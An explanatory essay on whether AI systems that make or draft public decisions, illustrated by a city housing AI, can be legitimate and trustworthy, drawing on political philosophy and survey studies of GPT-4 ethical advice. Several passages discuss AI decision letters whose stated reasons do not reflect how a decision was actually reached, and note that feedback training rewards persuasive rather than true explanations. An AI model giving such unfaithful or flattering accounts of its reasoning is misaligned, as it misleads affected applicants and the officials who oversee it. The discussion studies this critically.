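# Would people accept an AI policymaker's reasoning as legitimate and trustworthy?

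## What it means to accept an AI's reasons, and why accuracy does not settle it

Public authorities in many countries now use artificial intelligence (AI) when they make decisions about individual people. Such systems check eligibility for child allowances, calculate benefits, pick out vacancies for jobseekers and look for tax fraud, according to *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance* (Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik, 2024). An *AI policymaker* is an AI system that makes, recommends or drafts public decisions, or that simulates an official who does. Its *stakeholders* are the people the decision affects, citizens at large, and the officials who must use or defend it. Psychologists and survey researchers study whether stakeholders accept the reasoning of such systems, and political philosophers ask whether they should. It is easiest to measure how often the system gives the same answer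 as a human official, but a high rate of agreement does not settle either question.

### The housing case

Imagine that 100 households applied for a city's 12 empty flats last year. Housing officials read their files, gave out the flats and refused the other 88 households. The city then gives an AI the same files, with the outcomes removed, and has it choose 12 households. The AI's decisions match the officials' in 90 of the 100 files. Because of this, the city uses the AI for this year's list. One applicant gets a refusal with a two-sentence explanation, and she writes back to ask why.

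*Prediction accuracy* is how often a system's output matches a known outcome or the decision a human official made. Here it is 90%, which sounds high. The files might break down like this:

| | Officials gave a flat | Officials refused |
|---|---|---|
| **AI gives a flat** | 7 | 5 |
| **AI refuses** | 5 | 83 |

A rule that refused every household would have matched the officials' decisions in 88 files. Because the number of flats is fixed, every household the AI adds displaces another, so the ten disagreements amount to five families housed in place of five others. This doesn't make the AI a bad system, since the officials may have been wrong about those five. But the score can't show whether they were, because it measures only agreement with the officials.

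The applicant can use the figure to estimate whether the old office would also have refused her. In the test, the officials had refused 83 of the 88 households that the AI refused, so if this year's files resemble last year's, the chance is about 94%. But she wants to know what in her file counted against her, whether her medical certificate was in it, and whether anything she could send now would change the result. She may also doubt that the old office was fair. If its officials used to favour families who rang every week, a system that copies them closely will favour similar families, and doing so will raise its measured accuracy.

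The 90% figure is more useful to the official, since she learns roughly how much of her office's work the AI would reproduce. But she still can't tell which of this year's files are in the other 10%, and she has to attend the appeal hearing. A taxpayer can conclude that switching to the AI will leave most outcomes unchanged, which is good only if the old outcomes were good. Someone would have to examine the households' circumstances to find out whether the flats went to those that needed them most.

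More generally, accuracy cannot answer the applicant because it depends only on the decisions. Suppose two systems decide all 100 files identically, but one sends letters citing the council's points scheme and the other sends letters citing the applicant's surname. Both get the same accuracy score. So even a score of 100% cannot show that the stated reasons are good, or that they are *faithful reasoning*, meaning reasons that reflect what actually produced the decision.

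How much this matters depends on the job the AI has. If city planners use it to *simulate* the housing office, for example to see what would happen if the waiting list doubled, nobody loses a flat as a result, and the planners mostly want it to behave like the officials. When the AI *advises*, it ranks the files and an official decides. Researchers call this *hybrid decision-making*, a term that also covers arrangements in which human and AI share the decision. When it *drafts* the decision letter, the official may have already made up her mind, and the letter she signs can contain reasons she never had. When it *decides*, the result goes straight to the applicant. Lahusen and colleagues also distinguish software that aids a human decision from software whose output goes directly to the person concerned, and they add that the amount of human intervention varies. If an official approves three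 hundred recommendations a day without opening a file, the AI is in practice deciding, even if its formal role is to advise.

The applicant might also object to the decision, the stated reasons, or the right to decide. She might agree that the family with the disabled child should have had the flat but think the reasons in the letter are false. She might find the reasons sensible but deny that a computer program has the right to decide. Or she might think the decision is wrong but accept that the office was entitled to make it, as many people do when a court rules against them. A researcher who asks only whether people "accept" a decision can't tell these responses apart.

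### Believing in a right to decide, and having one

*Perceived legitimacy* is the belief of those subject to a decision that the decider had the right to make it and made it properly. The sociologist Weber (1922) argued in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization, Part III. Economy and Society* that custom and self-interest are too unreliable to support a system of authority, so every such system tries to cultivate a belief in its legitimacy. That belief can rest on tradition, on devotion to an exceptional leader, or on legality. A housing office depends on legality. People obey an impersonal order of rules, and they obey the official only as far as she acts within the scope of her office. Software seems to suit an impersonal order because it has no relatives to favour. But in Weber's scheme the right to issue commands belongs to those whom the rules have put in authority, so an AI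 lacks that right unless some rule gives it such a position.

Weber also saw that people may submit to an authority without believing it is legitimate, because they have no acceptable alternative. Someone who needs a cheap flat in an expensive city is in that position. If few refused applicants appeal, the city learns very little about what they think.

Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, thought Weber's influence on this subject an almost unqualified disaster, because if legitimacy is only belief, a government that lacks it has only a public relations problem. On Beetham's account, power is legitimate "because it can be justified in terms of" people's beliefs, rather than because people believe it is legitimate. Legitimacy has three levels: the power follows established rules, those rules can be justified by beliefs that the powerful and the subordinate share, and the subordinate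 have done something that expresses consent. For the housing office, this means asking whether the law lets it hand decisions to software, whether the city and its applicants share a view of who should judge need and how, and whether anyone has agreed. Beetham allows that consent given purely from self-interest still counts, as long as the society's conventions treat the act as consent, but it is doubtful that any convention yet treats ticking a box on a housing form that way.

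By Beetham's test, unlike Weber's, a system can lose legitimacy before people publicly acknowledge a problem. His example is the British electoral system, which he thought was losing legitimacy as its results matched the votes cast less and less. Suppose the city starts using its AI without announcing it, and most residents believe that a person should read a plea for housing. A poll taken the next day would find no change, but by Beetham's test the city's process would already be less legitimate.

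He goes further and calls it a misleading research strategy to ask people whether they think power is legitimate, since the relevant evidence (laws, public values, acts of consent) can be observed directly. This is persuasive for a long-established institution. It seems too strong for AI, because the laws are new, the conventions hardly exist, and asking people is one of the few ways to find out which beliefs a rule would have to satisfy. His objection is still a reason to ask people what a decision-maker ought to be like, as well as whether they approve of this one.

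Even Beetham's test measures power against the beliefs of a particular society. *Normative legitimacy* is whether the decider really had the right to decide, whatever people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes one widely held version, in which a merely effective authority claims a right to rule and enough people acquiesce, while a legitimate one actually has that right. The philosopher John Rawls treats legitimacy as a weaker demand than justice, so an institution can be legitimate and still unjust, and an applicant can consistently say that her refusal was unfair and that the office was entitled to issue it. Perceived and normative legitimacy can each exist without the other, since residents may be content with a system that no law permits, or loathe one that is lawful and well supervised. Philosophers dispute whether an AI could have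 a right to decide at all.

### Who has a say, how the office works, and what comes of it

Legitimacy matters most when an applicant is refused a flat, because people who are offered one don't need persuading to accept it. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, says that an argument for legitimacy has to establish a moral duty to obey decisions even when they go against one's own preferences. He finds two kinds of argument in Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. *Input legitimacy* is acceptance based on who has a say. On this view, the applicant should accept her refusal because the council that wrote the priority rules was elected by residents like her. *Output legitimacy* is acceptance based on how good the results are. On the output view, she should accept it because the scheme houses those in most need and leaves few flats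 empty. Scharpf also counts limits on government under output, including protection for minorities and individuals against the majority, so a scheme that housed people fast by passing over an unpopular group would fail to meet this standard.

The 90% agreement with past decisions supports neither argument well. An AI trained on old files reproduces what officials did, which may differ from what the elected council told them to do. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes how strictly German constitutional law treats this point. Interference with freedom or property needs a basis in statute, and the people who exercise public power must hold office through a chain of appointments that leads back to parliament. Exceptions, such as those for private bodies with special expertise, need explicit justification. Matching past decisions does not give an AI a place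 in that chain. Scharpf later wrote that, on reflection, output legitimacy should even have priority, and someone who shares that view might be more open to a capable AI. They would still need evidence about results, and agreement with last year's officials is at best indirect evidence of those.

In practice people may not separate wanting a say from wanting a particular result. Engel reports a laboratory experiment in which participants earned money by a tedious task and paid a 30% tax that went to organisations from a list of ten. They could pay to replace a random choice of recipient with one in which they had some influence, and they paid more for more influence. Most of them believed, correctly, that the others would also choose recipients they found acceptable, and Engel and his co-workers concluded that participants wanted a say mainly to get the result they liked. A housing applicant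 who demands to be heard may likewise want the flat more than the hearing. However, students giving away tax money are in a very different position from people without a home, and the result does not show that a say never matters for its own sake.

*Throughput legitimacy* is acceptance based on how the decision is made. Other scholars had already written about it when Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, set out to give a fuller theory of it for the European Union. For her, it covers what happens inside the political system, the "black box" between input and output. Her tests are efficiency, accountability, transparency and openness to consultation. A city could pass on input and output even if the applicant cannot find out how the office ranked her, no named person answers for the ranking, and tenants' groups had no part in setting up the system.

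Schmidt is concerned with institutions. Psychologists study something similar from the perspective of the people who deal with them. They call it *procedural justice*, the fairness of how people are treated in a decision, including voice, neutrality, respect and explanation. Tyler (1988), in *What Is Procedural Justice?*, analysed telephone interviews with 652 people in Chicago who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Seven things independently shaped their view of whether the authorities had acted fairly: the authorities' motivation to be fair, their honesty, their ethical conduct, the chance people had to put their case, the quality of the decision, the opportunities to correct errors, and the absence of bias. Accuracy affects the quality of the decision but does little for the other six, which are mostly what the applicant's letter is about when she asks why. Error correction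 is the closest of the seven to what writers on AI call *contestability*, the possibility for those affected to challenge a decision and have it reviewed.

*How do the courts create popular legitimacy* finds that courts owe their popular legitimacy partly to reaching the truth, but that the strongest effect of fair procedure on legitimacy is direct. That effect depends mainly on whether people think judges are trustworthy and concerned about them, and less on voice and neutrality. This evidence is all about human authorities, and people might doubt that software can be concerned about them. The findings also show how perceived legitimacy could rise for poor reasons. In *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States*, Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015) note with approval that American police reformers had come to treat legitimacy as public trust and confidence, whereas earlier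 debates focused on lawfulness. A housing AI that writes a courteous, personal letter to everyone it refuses might do well on that measure even if an applicant's new medical certificate never gets into the file.

### Trust, and what would deserve it

*Trust* is an attitude of relying on someone, and *trustworthiness* is the quality that makes someone deserve that reliance. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because you expect them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. They argue that predictability is not enough for trust. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but employees will keep bad news to themselves. In another of their examples, which is close to the housing office case, you may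 be able to predict exactly how someone will divide resources between the two of you and still be unwilling to depend on them.

Mayer and colleagues name three grounds for judging a party trustworthy. *Ability* is competence within a particular domain. *Benevolence* is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, aside from any profit motive. *Integrity* is keeping to principles that person finds acceptable. The 90% match with last year's files is evidence mainly of ability, and only of a narrow kind, since it shows little about a year in which the council changes its points scheme. It may also suggest some consistency with past practice, which bears on integrity, but Mayer and colleagues warn that consistency is not enough, because a party can be consistently self-serving. The applicant learns nothing about benevolence. The three can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one can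 be enough to undermine trust.

Their model was meant for people in organisations, and they restrict it to parties whom others perceive as acting with a will of their own. An AI may not have any goodwill to assess, so an applicant may reasonably consider the goodwill of the council that bought the system or the firm that built it instead. Lahusen and colleagues similarly distinguish between distrust of the AI's processes and outputs, of the authorities that handle it, and of the governments that are supposed to regulate it. A person can have one of these doubts without the others. Greater trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it, and Lahusen and colleagues also argue that conditional distrust can be valuable because it helps prevent misbehaviour.

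### Whose acceptance

Stakeholders want different things from an explanation. An applicant who is refused a flat wants grounds she can challenge, while the household that got it would probably prefer that nobody reopened the decision. Officials need reasons they can defend at an appeal, and they also have their own discretion and jobs to protect. Taxpayers might like a cheap system more than the people whose cases it decides, although some taxpayers will be applicants themselves one day.

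Research covers these groups unevenly. Members of the public are the easiest to recruit, both for surveys and for *vignette experiments*, in which people judge short descriptions of cases whose details researchers vary at random. But respondents who read about a refused housing application don't bear the consequences. Other studies question officials and policy experts, while people with an actual claim at stake appear mainly in records of real deployments. Many experiments also vary *source disclosure*, which is whether readers are told that a text or decision came from an AI or a human. When people then prefer the human, researchers often call this *algorithm aversion*, a preference for a human over an algorithm that does the task equally well or better. If "equally well" only means "equally accurately", the term also covers an applicant who isn't mistaken about accuracy but wants a human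 official because she can argue with one.

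## Philosophical arguments about whether an AI's reasons could bind people who disagree

Suppose the housing AI ranks families with young children above elderly applicants who have waited longer. Many thoughtful people disagree about whether this is right. A retired man near the bottom of the list thinks the ranking is morally wrong. He has the facts right, and learning more about the flats or the families would not change his mind. Does he still have a reason to accept the result?

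Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, argue that the usual ways of training an AI give him none. They have in mind *reasonable* disagreement, where each side holds a coherent moral outlook that is compatible with basic liberal values such as tolerance and respect for individual rights. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. People can have good reason to accept a decision they disagree with if it is probably morally correct, or if a democratic procedure produced it.
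2. The most promising methods for giving an AI human values are crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and constitutional AI.
3. None of these methods gives people good reason to think that the AI's controversial decisions are probably correct.
4. None of them is a democratic procedure.
5. So people who reasonably disagree with the controversial decisions of such an AI lack good reason to accept them.

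The first ground is our reason for deferring to a surgeon, and the second is our reason for accepting an election we lost. For Schuster and Kilov, either ground would be enough, and it need only be a good reason, even if there are good reasons on the other side.

### Could the AI simply know better?

In crowdsourcing, a system learns from examples labelled by many ordinary people, and it can become more accurate than they are. People struggle to recognise a blurred face, but a system trained on enough clear photographs of the same person can often identify it. Machine-learning researchers explain this with the Condorcet jury theorem. It says that when a question has a right answer and each voter independently has a better than even chance of getting it right, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. With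 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Perhaps an AI that learns from enough sound everyday moral judgments could work out the hard cases too.

The theorem also works in reverse. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, say because their culture undervalues the old, the majority is right about 2% of the time. With faces, a tester can check for errors by showing the system new photographs of Barack Obama and of the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd, and discover that it recognises only Obama. But nobody has an answer key for whether children should come before pensioners, so a tester can't tell whether the AI is extending good judgments or repeating a common prejudice. Delphi, an early system that learned from crowdsourced moral judgments, classed genocide as wrong but as "okay" if it creates jobs. That mistake is easy to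 spot because everyone agrees about genocide, but a similar mistake in a disputed case would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary difference of opinion.

One reply is that moral disputes often depend partly on facts. The city could study whether a year in an overcrowded flat harms a toddler more than a man of 75. If the AI had better evidence about this than the retired man, he would have reason to defer to it on that question, but not on how much the harm should count against eleven years of waiting.

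The other reply starts from the retired man's own fallibility. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that uncertainty is the rational response to widespread disagreement about norms, including disagreement about how moral reasons weigh against legal ones. If so, he should be less sure of his own view, but that doesn't give him a reason to adopt the AI's view over his neighbour's. Schuster and Kilov therefore seem right about the part of a moral question that no evidence settles. Human officials can't prove their moral expertise either, so if people have reason to accept their decisions on such questions, that reason must come from something other than proven expertise.

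### Does a public say in the training make it democratic?

Most advocates of crowdsourcing defend it on political grounds, as a way for a community to decide together what its machines should do. Schuster and Kilov test this defense using the example of organ transplants. Suppose the public is split over whether a history of substance abuse should lower a patient's place on the waiting list. In a referendum, people argue about a stated policy, vote on it, and can see how the votes produced the result. If thousands of people instead judge invented transplant cases and an AI learns from their answers, they never debate the policy, because it doesn't exist until the training ends, and they can't find out afterwards how their answers shaped it.

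In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for training chatbots, people compare possible outputs. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the chatbot to produce outputs that it scores highly. The raters know as little about the eventual policy as the crowdworkers do. The method also usually reduces everyone's feedback to a single score, so disagreement between raters is treated as noise and the majority's preferences prevail. *Position* (2026), which favours explicit principles over average preferences, adds that these preferences are whichever ones "annotation budgets happened to sample".

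In Constitutional AI, a model uses written principles to judge its own answers during training. Anthropic asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on such principles, and they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Participants agreed on most statements but split into two camps over others, including whether an AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights. Schuster and Kilov imagine a better version of this exercise, in which the public deliberates, adopts the contested principles, and picks the training examples. In their example, judges then use the resulting AI for advice on sentencing, and it recommends long prison terms for minor drug offences. Although the participants chose the wording of the principles, they did not choose this sentencing policy, could not have foreseen it, and can't fully work out how training on those principles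 led to it.

This is the most doubtful step in the argument, because voters are in a similar position with ordinary laws. A parliament that tells judges to consider the public good can't foresee every sentence they will impose, and it delegates whole areas of policy to agencies whose decisions no voter could predict. If the city council held an open debate and voted to train the housing AI on residents' judgments, that vote would be a democratic procedure, whatever one thinks of the training.

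Schuster and Kilov could answer that a judge publishes reasons, a higher court can correct her, and parliament can change the law when it dislikes the results. But a city could build some of these safeguards around an AI. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that the public keep revising the document that developers align the model to, so residents who saw pensioners moving down the list could ask for an amendment. Someone would still have to check whether the amendment changed the rankings.

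Their own proposal uses the example of a public health official who restricts smoking. She did not win an election and has no special moral expertise. They suggest that people still have reason to accept her decision, because elected bodies oversee her institution and because she can give a reasonable justification, which people can then contest. Neither condition is enough alone. An AI might one day meet both, provided that its stated reasons accurately reflect how it reached its decision.

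This is sensible, but it undercuts the first step of their argument. People have good reason to accept the official's decision even though it is neither a moral expert's verdict nor the result of a vote. So the failure of the three training methods shows only that training alone can't make a trained AI's decisions acceptable. They could still be acceptable, and the retired man should look at the institution around the AI before he makes up his mind.

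### The case for judging by results

Someone who cares about results will think this discussion should have started with what public decisions achieve. On their view, a housing office exists to house people and should use whichever procedure does that best. The philosopher Ted Lechterman, in Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026), describes the logic as simple: if AI reliably made better decisions than humans, human input would seem pointless. He adds that few people have argued outright for a complete handover of power. The position is more plausible for particular tasks.

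One attraction of using algorithms in government is better tax collection. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the legal philosopher Danaher says that revenue agencies are often short of staff and that people are not always good at seeing connections between separate pools of financial data. Using an algorithm to find more tax evasion can help fund schools and hospitals. Another attraction is consistency. Schuster and Kilov, despite their conclusion, point out that whether someone gets a kidney or a traffic ticket can depend on which human decides, whereas an AI can apply one procedure to everybody.

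Defenders of automation also argue that it is fairer. Danaher reports an argument by the legal scholar Tal Zarsky that taking away officials' discretion "protects minorities and other weaker groups" from biases that officials don't know they have. Zarsky suggests that the privileged majority may dislike automated profiling because human profilers tend to spare them. And in medicine, most patients would choose a poorly understood treatment over a well-understood one that works less well. On this view, the retired man shouldn't prefer a worse housing system merely because he can follow its reasoning.

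Danaher replies to Zarsky that programmers can build human biases into an algorithm, though careful programmers may be able to filter some out. A bigger difficulty is that people can judge a system by its results only if they agree on what results it should produce. Tax recovered is a fair measure of a tax audit system, but there is no similar measure of whether the city was right to put children before pensioners, because people disagree about which group should come first. The results-based case therefore gets weaker as moral disagreement grows, and it is weakest in disputes like the retired man's.

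The medical example doesn't carry over easily to government either. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) gives three reasons why patients can accept unexplained treatments: clinical trials measure whether the treatment works, patients have good grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. Often none of these conditions holds for governments. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because an algorithm predicts another arrest, nobody will find out what he would have done if released. Similarly, the city never observes how a household it refused would have fared in the flat.

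### Publicity, explanation and participation

A common objection to opaque AI is that public authority has to operate in public. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) describes this as a requirement of publicity, under which people must be able to understand and evaluate the reasoning behind decisions. This is hard when machine-learning systems are so complex. Publicity requires both that there be reasons connecting the law to the facts of the particular case and that people have access to those reasons.

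An AI can fail to give an acceptable reason even if the city publishes everything. Suppose it refuses a woman a flat because her file resembles those of past tenants who fell behind on rent. The prediction may be accurate, but the reason is about those other tenants. A points scheme also sorts people into categories, but the council chose those categories openly, and an applicant can show that she doesn't belong in one. It is much harder to show that she doesn't resemble past tenants in some combination of four hundred variables. A more lenient version of the publicity requirement permits such a tool if the authority gave public reasons for adopting it and appeals go to humans who can explain their own rulings.

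Lazar argues that publicity is part of what legitimacy is. He separates the questions of *what* the powerful decide, *how* they decide it, and *who* is entitled to decide, and a good result settles only the first. He imagines a town whose residents agree to appoint 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, tells them privately, and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some litter that you didn't drop. The town did appoint him, but he can't show you that it did, so Lazar thinks the town failed to give him authority over you.

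Lazar therefore concludes that the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community that authorises them, and not only to the person a decision goes against. The explanations must let a reasonably competent citizen work out whether the power is legitimate. Nobody would need to understand the inside of a neural network. The city would have to disclose which rules the housing AI applies, what data it learned from, whether changing an irrelevant detail changes a ranking, whether small errors in a file would change the outcome, and which officials approved all this and on whose authority. If disclosure would help people game the system, elected representatives could examine the information in confidence.

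An advantage of this argument is that it doesn't depend on explanations making anyone happier. One weakness for the retired man is that the city might satisfy it without ever explaining his own refusal, since Lazar allows that explaining the system as a whole can sometimes be enough. Lazar thinks whether it is enough depends on the stakes, which are high for someone who needs a home.

Danaher uses *algocracy* for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit what humans can do. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by leaving less room for both. His example is an Amazon warehouse where software puts goods wherever there is space, so a book may sit next to a kettle. Workers know the purpose of the arrangement but can't find anything unless the software directs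 them. Danaher fears that public administration could gradually become like this, with good reasons for each step.

Legitimacy may not require participation in every decision. Citizens don't choose whom the tax office audits, and few people think this makes audits illegitimate. Danaher argues that citizens must at least be able to scrutinise the factors behind the choice, and that knowing the system catches evaders is not enough. His argument therefore depends mainly on comprehension. It is also dated, because he was writing in 2016 about data-mining programs that gave only a score. Current language models can discuss a decision at length in ordinary words, and a housing applicant could question one at any hour, which most housing offices don't offer. But if the explanations don't accurately reflect how the decision was made, people may only feel that they understand it.

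Danaher thinks these systems have real benefits, so he does not think we should simply get rid of them. He doubts that human review solves the problem, because ordinary citizens and judges would have to rely on technical experts to tell them what the algorithm did. The experts would then hold the power that the public had lost.

### Human officials also fail these tests

One reply is that people can't see inside an official's head either. Officials misremember their motives, and someone may have come up with the reasons in a refusal letter after the decision was made. Nobody can trace how a vote in a council election affected the decision on a particular flat. If these failings make an AI illegitimate, they seem to make the housing office illegitimate too.

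Lazar rejects this gloomy view of human reasoning, but says his argument doesn't depend on it. An office can show which procedure it followed, what evidence it used, what rationale it gave, whether it treated like cases alike, and who had authority, without examining anyone's private thoughts. An AI-assisted office could in principle do the same. Schuster and Kilov add that researchers can inspect and alter an AI's internal processes in ways impossible with a brain, so the opacity of human reasoning is a poor reason to demand little from AI. Danaher accepts that we already defer to experts, but regards this as a compromise we should improve on if we can.

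The comparison with humans answers the demand that an AI reveal every cause of its decision, since no official could do that either. But it doesn't excuse a city that replaces an office that has files, named officials and an appeals panel with a system that has none of these. If the old office sent two-line refusals and lost the paperwork, the AI may well be an improvement, and critics should acknowledge that. A prejudiced official harms the people whose files reach her desk, and a colleague may decide differently, whereas a prejudice in the AI affects every file in the city. Schuster and Kilov object to AI partly because it can turn scattered unfairness into a fixed feature of an institution.

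### A well-aligned AI that people reject

The legal scholar Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that the public could refuse to recognise the housing AI's authority even if engineers solved the technical problems and it pursued exactly the right goals. Such an AI would be aligned, meaning that it safely pursued the right objectives, but its legitimacy would still depend on who had the right to set those objectives and whether the people living under the system accepted that right.

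His main evidence is social media. Platforms let far more people publish and organise, but still faced a crisis of legitimacy as users asked why a few companies should set the rules for public speech. This is suggestive but not a clean test, because many critics also thought the platforms produced bad results, such as disinformation, and their anger may have been partly about those results. The logical point doesn't need the example, since someone can do exactly what you would want done and still have had no right to do it.

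Abiri proposes three principles for making recognition more likely. *Integration* means that the rules for an AI should come from institutions the community already treats as entitled to make them. The council, not the software supplier, would decide in public session how many points a young child is worth, and would have to respond to petitions to change the rules. *Familiarity* means giving rules and reasons in forms that local people know how to use. The city would publish a short rulebook in plain language, keep its categories stable, log every change, and use the same vocabulary in its letters. *Contestation* means that people can get a credible review of a decision. The retired man could appeal to an impartial body with a deadline, full access to the records, and the power to reverse the decision. The city would publish how often appeals succeed and which rules they changed.

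These principles fit the philosophical objections quite well. Integration addresses Lazar's question of who decides, familiarity addresses comprehension, and contestation addresses the accountability that Schuster and Kilov want. Together they give the retired man a reason to treat the ranking as his city's decision and a way to challenge it, though they don't make him agree about children and pensioners.

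Still, Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief that power is rightful, and he cites Beetham for this, although Beetham attacked that definition. The definition matters because a city could win recognition it doesn't deserve by only imitating the three principles. Abiri calls such imitation "legitimacy-washing", meaning consultations that give nobody a voice and appeals that never change an outcome.

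### What public acceptance can prove

Abiri describes a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang that shows how much perceived legitimacy can differ from actual legitimacy. They found that legal formalities, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made policies seem more legitimate to respondents in China, even policies that censored online speech. Signs of fair treatment, such as being heard and respected, had a larger effect.

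Whether acceptance tells us anything about legitimacy depends first on what one thinks legitimacy requires. If it requires a basis in statute, a poll is irrelevant and the city needs a legal opinion. If it requires consent, acceptance is part of legitimacy, provided people knew what they were accepting and had a tolerable alternative. Lazar thinks that people who can't tell whether an authority treats them as equals are not in an equal relationship with it, so when the public has good reason to be bewildered, that is itself a defect. But he also insists that feeling you understand is different from understanding, and gives the example of conspiracy theorists who are sure they understand American politics.

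In other cases acceptance is evidence, and it is stronger when people would be less likely to accept a bad system. Suppose 80% of residents would accept the housing AI if it followed the council's rules, and 75% would accept it if it secretly ignored them, because its letters would be equally polite. Someone who starts with even odds that the AI follows the rules, then meets a randomly chosen resident who accepts it, should become about 52% confident that it does. If residents had read an independent audit, and 80% would still accept a system that followed the rules but only 20% would accept one that broke them, the same meeting should raise that confidence to 80%. A poll would show 80% approval of a rule-following system in both cases, so the approval rate alone doesn't show how strong the evidence is.

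So acceptance counts for more when people know how the system works, have heard from its critics, and include those who lost out, and when the AI did not write the case for accepting it. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats human preferences as evidence about what an AI should do, but not as the final standard, and warns that language models can write polished reconciliations where people still disagree. Training on human feedback adds to this problem because it rewards a model for text that raters approve of. If such a model drafts the refusal letters and residents find them convincing, the city learns that the training worked, but it would learn the same thing if the reasons were false. It would learn more by giving the retired man his file, an adviser who thinks the ranking is wrong, and a month to appeal, and then asking him again.

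## Ratings of AI and human reasoning, with the source hidden and revealed

Suppose the refused housing applicant receives two letters explaining why other families came first, one by an AI and one by an official. If she says the official's letter is better, she may be reacting to the text or to knowing that an official wrote it. Researchers separate these by showing some readers both texts without the sources and other readers the same texts with the sources named. The gap between the AI's ratings and the human's when the source is hidden is the effect of the text. The change in this gap when the source is revealed is the effect of the label. Algorithm aversion can only appear in the label effect, because a reader who dislikes the AI's letter without knowing its source is judging only the text.

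### Ethical advice from GPT-4 and from a newspaper columnist

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used twenty dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, also answered each dilemma. The researchers gave the model one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that differences in style would matter less. They chose dilemmas published after the model's release, so the model could not have learned Appiah's answers.

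In the pilot, readers did not know who had written each answer. They were 100 members of the public recruited online, 69 business students, and 17 clergy and academics from a panel of 18. Some readers rated the usefulness of single answers, and ratings of the AI's answers did not differ significantly from ratings of Appiah's. Others saw both answers and picked the more useful one, choosing the AI's 57% of the time. This result was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.035; the usual threshold is 0.05).

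This preference came mostly from members of the public, who chose the AI's answer 59.6% of the time. The business students chose it 51.3% of the time and the experts 55.5%, and neither figure differs significantly from an even split. Meincke and colleagues say that experts judged the two kinds of advice equally valuable, but only eleven experts made these choices. Their answers are compatible with a true rate of choosing the AI anywhere from about a third to three quarters of the time, so the study could have missed a large preference in either direction.

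For the main study, they recruited 642 people online, randomly assigned each to one of three conditions, and showed each person five of the dilemmas. The percentages below are shares of choices, not of people.

| What participants saw | What they had to choose | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Whom they would rather get advice from | 72.6% | 27.4% |
| Both answers, sources shown | The more useful answer | 53.2% | 46.8% |
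| Both answers, sources hidden | The more useful answer | 46.3% | 53.7% |

Between the first two conditions, the share of participants choosing the human fell by 19.4 percentage points. The odds of choosing the AI rose by a factor of 2.6 (95% confidence interval 2.05 to 3.35), so the change is very unlikely to be due to chance. Meincke and colleagues conclude that people lose much of their aversion once they see how good the advice is. But as they acknowledge, the question also changed. Someone may prefer to discuss a problem with a person, who can ask questions in return, and still find the AI's written advice more useful. It is unclear how much of the drop came from reading the advice and how much from the new wording. It is also unclear how much of the original 72.6% reflected algorithm aversion, because those participants had not yet seen evidence that the AI's advice was as good as the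 expert's.

The human's share fell by another 6.9 points between the second condition, which showed the sources, and the third, which hid them. The question and answers were the same in both, so the drop measures the effect of the label. It is statistically significant (p = 0.005) but fairly small. With the sources shown, the choices did not differ significantly from an even split. Meincke and colleagues describe the last condition as reducing algorithm aversion to 46.3%, which is misleading, because people who don't know which answer came from an algorithm can't be rejecting it out of aversion to algorithms.

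In four of the twenty dilemmas, contrary to the general pattern, participants favoured the AI less after reading its advice than before. These were mostly unemotional questions, such as whether one may move unattended beach gear, and Appiah had told the reader plainly what to do while GPT-4's advice was abstract. A programming error removed the attention checks meant to follow each dilemma, which probably made the answers noisier.

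### What blind readers are responding to

In earlier blind comparisons, participants favoured AI more strongly. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 286 American adults to compare ten pairs of short passages on why an action, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, is or isn't wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair and a philosophy undergraduate wrote the other. Participants rated GPT-4 as more intelligent, rational, fair, virtuous and trustworthy than the student, and agreed with it more, but did not rate it as more compassionate. These differences were consistent across people but not large. On trustworthiness, the typical participant favoured GPT-4 in only one more pair than they favoured the student.

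Next, Aharoni and colleagues revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair, and asked participants to say which. About 80% of them got more than half the pairs right. They did not rate the passages again, so the study measures only how people judged the text without being told its source. Knowing the source might have lowered the ratings, since the same people who had preferred the AI's moral reasoning said they were fairly unwilling to ask a chatbot for moral advice (2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5).

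Undergraduates are a weak comparison, even though the researchers picked the best passages from 68 students. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger one, comparing GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with Appiah. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the AI's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. Meincke and colleagues object that the newspaper had published some of these dilemmas before the model's training data ended, so the model may have seen them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should be skeptical of such tests because the column's questions are so difficult.

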